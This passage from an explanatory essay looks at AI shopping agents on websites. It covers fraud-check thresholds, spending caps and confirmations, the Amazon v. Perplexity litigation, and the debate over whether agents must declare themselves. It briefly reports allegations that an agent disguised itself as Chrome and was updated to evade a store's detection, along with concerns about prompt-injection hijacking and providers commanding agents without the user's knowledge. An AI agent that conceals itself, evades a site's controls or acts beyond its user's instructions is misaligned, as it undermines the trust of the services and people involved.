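Checking only the flagged agents is cheapest. A check can be worthwhile even when the evidence is too weak to justify blocking. With the new email address, p is 0.6%, well below the 2.4% threshold for blocking, but allowing the purchase would still cost $1.19 on average. Checking it would cost about 62 cents, including losses from impostors who pass the check.

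These totals don't show who bears the harm. If the bank refunds Ana, the rail company may care less about L than she does. False alarms can also affect the same people repeatedly. A customer whose screen reader makes her look like a program might be checked at every purchase, while most customers are never checked.

### Limits that work whoever is at the controls

Loosemore's version of "know your agent" covers more than the identity checks that companies sell under that name. When an agent carries evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, the service checks that evidence and keeps a record. His approach also limits the action itself with a spending cap, a request for the person to confirm, a receipt and a way to undo. He relies on these limits for software that arrives with no evidence.

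The rail company could apply all four to Ana's account.

| Limit | How it could work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The account can spend at most €150 a day unless Ana raises the limit from her phone | The thief buys a €90 ticket |
| Fresh confirmation | Ana's phone shows the passenger, date and price before payment | She approves without reading, or her agent can answer the message itself |
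| Receipt | The company emails the address Ana registered before this visit | She reads it after the train has left |
| Undo | Ana can cancel for a few hours and get a refund to the card that paid | The thief travels within the hour |

If the site sends the receipt to the email address on the order, the thief can enter his own and Ana won't see it. If the site will refund a different card, he can buy a ticket with her money, cancel it and keep the refund.

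None of these limits requires the company to know whether a human or an agent made the purchase. They also apply to a thief who types Ana's password by hand, and to her own agent when it picks the wrong day.

The limits also raise the threshold for blocking. If a cap and an easy refund reduce L from $200 to $50 in the shop example, the threshold rises from 2.4% to 9.1%. The detector's flags are right 8.7% of the time, so blocking a flagged purchase would now cost slightly more than letting it through. A site that turns away too many honest agents can therefore turn away fewer by lowering L, even without a better detector.

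Confirmation has a drawback too, because Ana sent an agent so that she wouldn't have to attend to the purchase herself. Loosemore reserves confirmation for unusual or irreversible requests. The rail company might ask about a new passenger name or an unfamiliar email address, but not about the ticket Ana buys every Friday.

Loosemore's diagram of the checks also includes a stricter rule, "No signature, no entry." This could work on a separate channel for agents that declare themselves. On the rail company's ordinary website, it would shut out Ana as well as her agent, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Loosemore doesn't want services to depend on detecting agents.

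Loosemore is less sure that what works for payments will work for benefits, health or housing. A price cap is no use in an application for disability support, and a patient who loses a hospital appointment may wait months for another. Limits on individual actions also don't reduce the number of requests. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. People using AI filed those objections, not agents acting alone, and every objection could have the property owner's full permission. Loosemore says know-your-agent checks won't solve all of these problems.

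### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon wants to keep some agents out altogether, even when its customers send them. Its lawsuit against Perplexity concerns the Assistant, an optional agent in Perplexity's Comet browser.

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and includes an AI assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The user's browser then communicates with Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that the company's AI products could not use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

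According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon says that it detected Comet in its store in August 2025 and complained, and that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection. On October 31, Kaba (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued a few days later.

The main issue was whether the Assistant needed Amazon's permission in addition to its users' permission. Wu points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the district court found the Assistant had acted with the users' permission.

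Amazon argued that it did, because the store contains private accounts and payment details and an attacker could hijack the agent through prompt injection. Amazon also complained that the agent interfered with the store's personalized shopping experience and that Comet posed as a human customer using Google Chrome. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Amazon's complaint that Perplexity's trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. It accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business.

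Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both, according to Mondaq. She relied on the earlier case *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company needed permission from Facebook as well as from Facebook's users. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. An appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, put the order on hold eight days later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

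On August 4 the Ninth Circuit canceled the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

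An order of this kind also requires evidence of harm that money cannot repair. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. The court found this argument weak and was not convinced by the security concerns either, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

The ruling covers only the two hacking laws and this one product, and it assesses only who was likely to win. ZwillGen notes that the court concluded Perplexity was not the one accessing Amazon, so it did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorization. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

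A court might treat a cloud agent differently, because its operator's servers contact the website directly. Wu says agents increasingly run on their providers' computers, and he considers the location of the software a poor test of responsibility. For now, the ruling most helps the makers of local agents, which websites find hardest to identify. Operators of cloud agents face more legal risk, even though they can easily sign their requests.

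Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Amazon now relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about how its servers work (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). No court has yet made a final decision on Amazon's claims.

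Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray cite LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat this as unauthorized access under the CFAA, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Amazon also has a more direct remedy, because its customer terms let it close the accounts of people who use forbidden agents. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had done so to anyone using the Assistant.

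A website can block an agent it recognizes without a court order. On the evening of September 20, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent was breaking Amazon's terms. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and cannot see people's passwords.

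### Should agents have to declare themselves?

Much of the case for undeclared agents rests on the idea that a browser acts on its user's behalf. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, argues that people are free to choose how they experience a website. Amazon's search results include paid promotions, and a customer may prefer an agent that ignores them. If a site can forbid an agent through its terms of service and hold the agent's maker responsible, it could do the same to a browser that blocks advertisements.

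The post also defends Comet's use of Chrome's name. Websites often disable features in browsers they don't recognize, so browser makers have long imitated one another. Chrome's user-agent string contains the names Mozilla and Safari, and the Vivaldi browser mostly uses Chrome's string. Using Chrome's string is therefore poor evidence of intent to deceive. This defense doesn't fully address Amazon's complaint, though, because Amazon had asked Perplexity directly to identify its agent.

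Accessibility is another reason to allow undeclared agents. Under Mozilla's principles for the web, which the post quotes, people using assistive technology should not need a site's permission. An agent can serve as assistive technology for someone who cannot use a mouse or follow a crowded page. Declaring the agent might reveal that person's disability, and a site that blocked all agents would block them too. Mozilla was among the groups that supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the Ninth Circuit thought gave the clearest description of how Comet works.

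Websites also have a reasonable case. Amazon says that a service that makes purchases for customers should operate openly and respect a store's decision not to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants. A store that knows an agent is present can also choose suitable checks and contact the operator if something goes wrong.

Educated Guesswork itself offers some of the best support for this view. Perplexity can update Comet remotely, and a browser's maker could in principle send it commands that the user never requested. Requests from Ana's laptop therefore don't prove that Ana is directing them. Wu would let an agent inherit its user's permission while it runs her errand, but not when the provider uses her session for its own purposes. A store never sees the user's instructions, and it would have trouble telling these two cases apart if it didn't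 know which provider was involved.

Both companies also have commercial motives. Amazon earns money from advertisements that an agent can skip, and its own "Buy for Me" agent shops on other retailers' sites. Perplexity wants people to use its browser. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman sees no easy answer. He says people might break the law unknowingly if sites could impose binding rules on every visitor's software. But he also says Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and asks why the law shouldn't back them.

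Requiring agents to declare themselves would do little about impostors. A criminal with a private tool would ignore the rule, and the thief with Ana's password could obey it by truthfully declaring the same product she uses. The benefit would come from honest agents, but their makers have little reason to cooperate if declaring an agent gets it blocked.

A duty to disclose is easiest to defend if it covers agents that sign in or pay, where mistakes are expensive, and if the site responds with extra checks rather than an automatic refusal. It would not settle whether a store may refuse agents for purely commercial reasons. Even without a law, the rail company can encourage disclosure by offering declared agents a higher spending cap or fewer confirmations. An undeclared agent could still buy Ana's ticket, but she might have to confirm the purchase on her phone.
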